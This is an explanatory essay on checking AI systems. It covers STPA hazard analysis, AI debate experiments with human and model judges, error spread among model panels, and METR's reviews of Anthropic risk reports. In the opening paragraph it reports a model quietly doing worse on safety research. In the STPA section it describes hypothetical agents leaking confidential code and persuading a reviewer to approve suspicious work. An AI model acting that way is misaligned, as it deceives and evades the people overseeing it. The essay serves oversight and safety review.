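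Models can share a blind spot because they were trained on the same data or because the same people rated their answers. If the assistant's developer also sells the system under review, it may have an interest in the verdict. An AI may also not do its best on every kind of work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

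An objection from such an assistant is more useful than its approval because the team can check the objection. If the assistant mentions the stuck sensor, the team can test the sensor, whichever company made the assistant.

### A structured hazard analysis for AI

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have published frameworks for managing risk. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, points out that these frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts but no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius proposes STPA, the method that engineers already use to look for dangerous commands in aircraft and cars. It has four stages, which would look like this for the unloading agent:

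1. The team lists the losses it wants to avoid, such as a fire, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a pump running while the tank is full.
2. It draws a map of everyone and everything that gives commands or sends information back, including the agent, the operator, the driver and the level sensor.
3. It asks how each command could be unsafe. The agent might fail to stop the pump, stop it at the wrong moment, or restart it too soon.
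4. It looks for the causes of each unsafe command. The sensor may be stuck, or the operator may have switched off the agent's warnings to get the tankers out faster.

Mylius tried the method on an imaginary AI company that uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. In one resulting scenario, staff notice that the agent is sending out confidential code but delay shutting it down because of pressure to finish a project. In another, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve suspicious work. No part breaks in either scenario, so a method that looks only for broken parts could miss both.

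Mylius suggests that LLMs could take over some of this work because STPA breaks a vague question into small, clearly defined tasks. STPA also traces each cause to an unsafe command, a hazard and a loss, so a reviewer can question any link, and the team can find the entries it has to revise when the system changes, as AI systems often do. LLMs could also help with the volume of work, since experts are expensive and a single command can have several unsafe versions, each with several causes. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Judging by the defects they found, an analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

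However, Mylius did not test how well LLMs do these tasks, and cites a 2025 review in which Graydon and Lehman consider AI-written safety arguments experimental until research proves them valid. The demonstration also doesn't show whether STPA finds more than other methods, because Mylius compared its results with a published safety argument that was only a sketch and was bound to have gaps. A better test would give two teams the same system and the same number of hours, with only one team using STPA. Mylius also discusses the usual complaints that STPA is slow, costly, subjective and unfamiliar to AI companies, and recommends a small trial by one or two people.

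A trail of where each entry came from doesn't reveal missing entries. The third stage would require an LLM to consider that the agent might not stop the pump, but whether it raises the possibility of a stuck sensor in the fourth stage still depends on the model's knowledge and whether it applies it. An LLM can also leave a controller off the map in the second stage, as with the tool by Tetteh and colleagues. If an LLM will also help monitor the running agent, it belongs on the map too, but it may leave itself out.

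Recent tests give another reason to keep people in charge of the open-ended stages. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's findings of fast progress, with the greatest gains where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing such a test requires thinking of a weakness that nobody has checked for yet, which is also the hard part of a hazard analysis. An LLM could therefore fill in the third stage, while people draw the map and search for causes themselves before looking at the LLM's.

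### Two AIs that argue before a judge

Reviewers can also have AIs check each other. In an AI debate, two copies of a capable model argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Each answer in a debate has both a defender and a critic, whereas an AI devil's advocate only attacks the prevailing view.

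*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports a test in which 507 people recruited online judged claims about ten technologies that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and exascale computing. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one and rated their confidence. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and the person chose again. For comparison, some people questioned a single Claude that defended either the true statement or the false one.

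After reading a debate, some people discussed it in groups. In the human groups, two to four people chatted for three to ten minutes, with a researcher coordinating. In the mixed groups, one person chatted with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each instructed to defend one of the statements. The researchers also formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate but never talked, and combined their separate answers into a vote.

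| Condition | Correct at first | After the AI's arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing | 51% | 49% | – |
| Debate | 41% | 58% | – |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 51% | 58% | – |
| Debate, then a human group | 52% | 63% | 62% |
| Debate, then a mixed group | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of three | 43% | 63% | – |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% | – |

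Only the gains in the plain debate condition and in the two votes were statistically significant. Of the 92 people in the plain debate condition, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 did the reverse. Of the 80 who heard one AI, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. A reviewer who talks through a risk report with a single assistant may likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

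The evidence that debate beats a single AI is weaker than it looks. The plain debate condition had only 92 people, who started well below 50% accuracy and finished at 58%, which isn't clearly better than chance. Adding the people who read a debate before joining a group brings the total to 324, and accuracy across all of them rose from 48% to 59%. That final score is clearly better than chance, but the ten-point gap between these 324 people and those who heard one AI could still be luck.

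Discussion among people didn't improve accuracy or reduce it much. In the human groups, six people corrected a wrong answer and seven gave up a right one, compared with nine and six in the mixed groups. The mixed groups' lower scores aren't evidence against the two LLMs, because people in those groups had already gained less from the debate before they encountered the LLMs. One warning sign was that, among people in the human groups who had started with a false belief about the technology, average confidence rose from 63 to 68 during the discussion while accuracy stayed at 48%.

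The votes did better mainly because of arithmetic. When three people err independently, their majority is right 63% of the time if each is right 59% of the time, but only 37% of the time if each is right 41% of the time. Voting therefore strengthens whichever way people already lean, and works best after something has moved most of them towards the truth.

### AI judges and the spread of errors

The same study used LLMs as judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. The title is a little harsh on the larger models, which were still right more often than people after debate. Their training probably covered many of the facts, so a debate gave them less new information.

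The researchers tested how errors spread by giving some LLM judges a true belief about the technology and others a false one, then putting them in panels of three or seven. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion left accuracy at about 50%, but requiring a consensus lowered it from 49% to 44%. Most of the drop came from panels in which two of the three judges had received the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

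When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Switching had little to do with who was right. In panels of three copies that didn't have to reach a consensus, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. The copies had no social reason to agree, but the result looks much like the pressure for unanimity that Janis described.

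When seven judges were drawn from five different models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of seven copies of one model fell slightly, from 51% to 48%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the gain may not come only from using different models. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that discussion among copies of one model can turn right answers into wrong ones, and that a team that wants AIs to discuss a case should use different models.

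Both debaters in the experiment were copies of the same model, so they shared blind spots. If Claude doesn't think of the stuck sensor, neither side will bring it up. Every question in the experiment included one true statement, while in a real review both sides may be wrong. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts in each field check them. People reviewing an AI system could use a debate to examine a particular claim, such as "The agent stops the pump whenever the level reading is unreliable", but they would still have to search for hazards separately.

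### METR's review of a risk report

Outside review is a stronger check because the reviewers bring their own evidence. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for that factor. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation.

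METR also read a private version of the report, which expressed less certainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate for 1.97, but it understated how close the company was to its threshold.

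In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on internal data and interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times.

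Anthropic's public position then changed. In a securities filing that same week, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's work may have contributed, since Anthropic had read the review before publication to redact it. But Anthropic also had its own data and newer models, and could have reached the same conclusion alone.

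The case does not show groupthink, because Anthropic's staff wrote their doubts into the private report rather than suppressing them. The firmer public wording could have come from commercial caution or careless summarizing, and nothing suggests that an AI assistant narrowed anyone's view. The reviewers also had to change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration.

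An earlier review is a better example of outsiders catching faulty reasoning. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that the report had counted one missing answer as a "no". This may have been a slip, but it resembles mistaking silence for agreement, one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink. METR also criticized the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. A team that checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed these faults.

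Outside reviewers aren't fully independent either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the August report, was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

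METR took no payment for the November assessment, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic supplied free use of its AI, mostly for data analysis. Data analysis is a fairly safe use because a second person can rerun the calculations. It would be riskier to have Claude decide which parts of the interviews about Claude were worth reading.

### Who should do which checks

Most of the protections used in the tank analysis also work, without change, for analyzing an AI system. People can write their own lists first, save every AI answer, keep an objection open until somebody answers it with a fact, and record "don't know" when they don't know. None of these protections depends on which model the assistant uses.

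For other checks, such as looking for gaps in the hazard list, reading the agent's logs or criticizing the draft, the team should use an assistant from a different developer than the system under review. This reduces the overlap in blind spots but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies also make correlated errors. The team can measure part of the overlap by testing assistants on 20 logs that each contain a known fault. Suppose an assistant from the agent's own developer misses eight faults and one from another company misses five. If their errors were unrelated, they would miss about two of the same faults. If the second assistant's five misses are all among the first's eight, it still catches three faults that the first missed, but the pair misses five faults instead of about two.

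People have to do some of the work without AI. They should map who controls what, decide what counts as a serious fault and write the faulty logs, because a model can't be relied on to plant the faults that it would overlook. They should also read a random sample of the logs that the assistant has passed. If a sample of 60 contains no serious faults, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the passed logs contain one. Lowering that 5% to 1% takes a clean sample of about 300 logs, which would probably still miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 deliveries.

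The team therefore also needs tests that don't depend on anyone's reading. Before the agent handles solvent, the operator can fill the tank with water, jam the level sensor and see whether the pump stops.
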